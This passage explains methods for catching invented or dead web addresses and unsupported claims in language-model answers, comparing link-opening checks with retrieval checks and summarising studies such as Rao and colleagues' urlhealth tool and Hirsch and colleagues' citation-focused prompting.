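If the model does write addresses, software can check them before the user sees the answer. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a fixed step in AI-Q that compares citations with the pages actually retrieved and removes addresses it cannot verify. A program can also simply test whether each address opens. The two checks make different mistakes:

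| Address | Does it open? | Was it retrieved? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, leads nowhere | Removed | Removed |
| Invented, but opens some page | Kept | Removed |
| Retrieved, but now dead | Removed | Kept |
| Correctly remembered | Kept | Removed |

Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool of the second type, called urlhealth, which also looks addresses up in the archive. The models answered 435 questions and could check and replace their addresses over several rounds. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because sites blocked it or limited its requests.

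These reductions probably overstate the tool's effect. The earlier figures appear to come from the lists of search results, whereas the later ones describe the addresses in the models' final answers. Only 0.5% to 2.4% of the addresses that the models proposed while they had the tool were dead, so most of the drop seems to have come from something other than replacing bad addresses.

A tool that checks web addresses helps only if the model acts on the results. In a preliminary test, GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. Across as many as 14 rounds, 48 addresses labelled hallucinated persisted, and 7.5% of the addresses in the model's final answers were dead. One possible reason is that flagged addresses remain in the text the model is processing, where it can copy them as easily as any others. Software that deletes flagged addresses automatically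 would not depend on the model to remove them.

Full bibliographic references are harder to check than addresses. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a checker for them. Rao and colleagues report that it was 97% accurate on artificial test cases but 90% on real ones.

When no retrieved page supports a claim, the remaining option is to leave the claim out. Removing only the link is not enough, because the claim itself may be wrong. Amani and colleagues had a language model with web search rate the accuracy of ChatGPT's claims from 1 to 5. Claims that the adjacent citation supported averaged 3.47, and those that no retrieved page supported averaged 2.84. To prevent such unsupported claims, Hirsch and colleagues told the model that writes the report to avoid uncited information. They also gave it passages from the original pages instead of another model's notes. Together, these changes raised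 the share of claims that the citations supported by 5% without making the reports worse.
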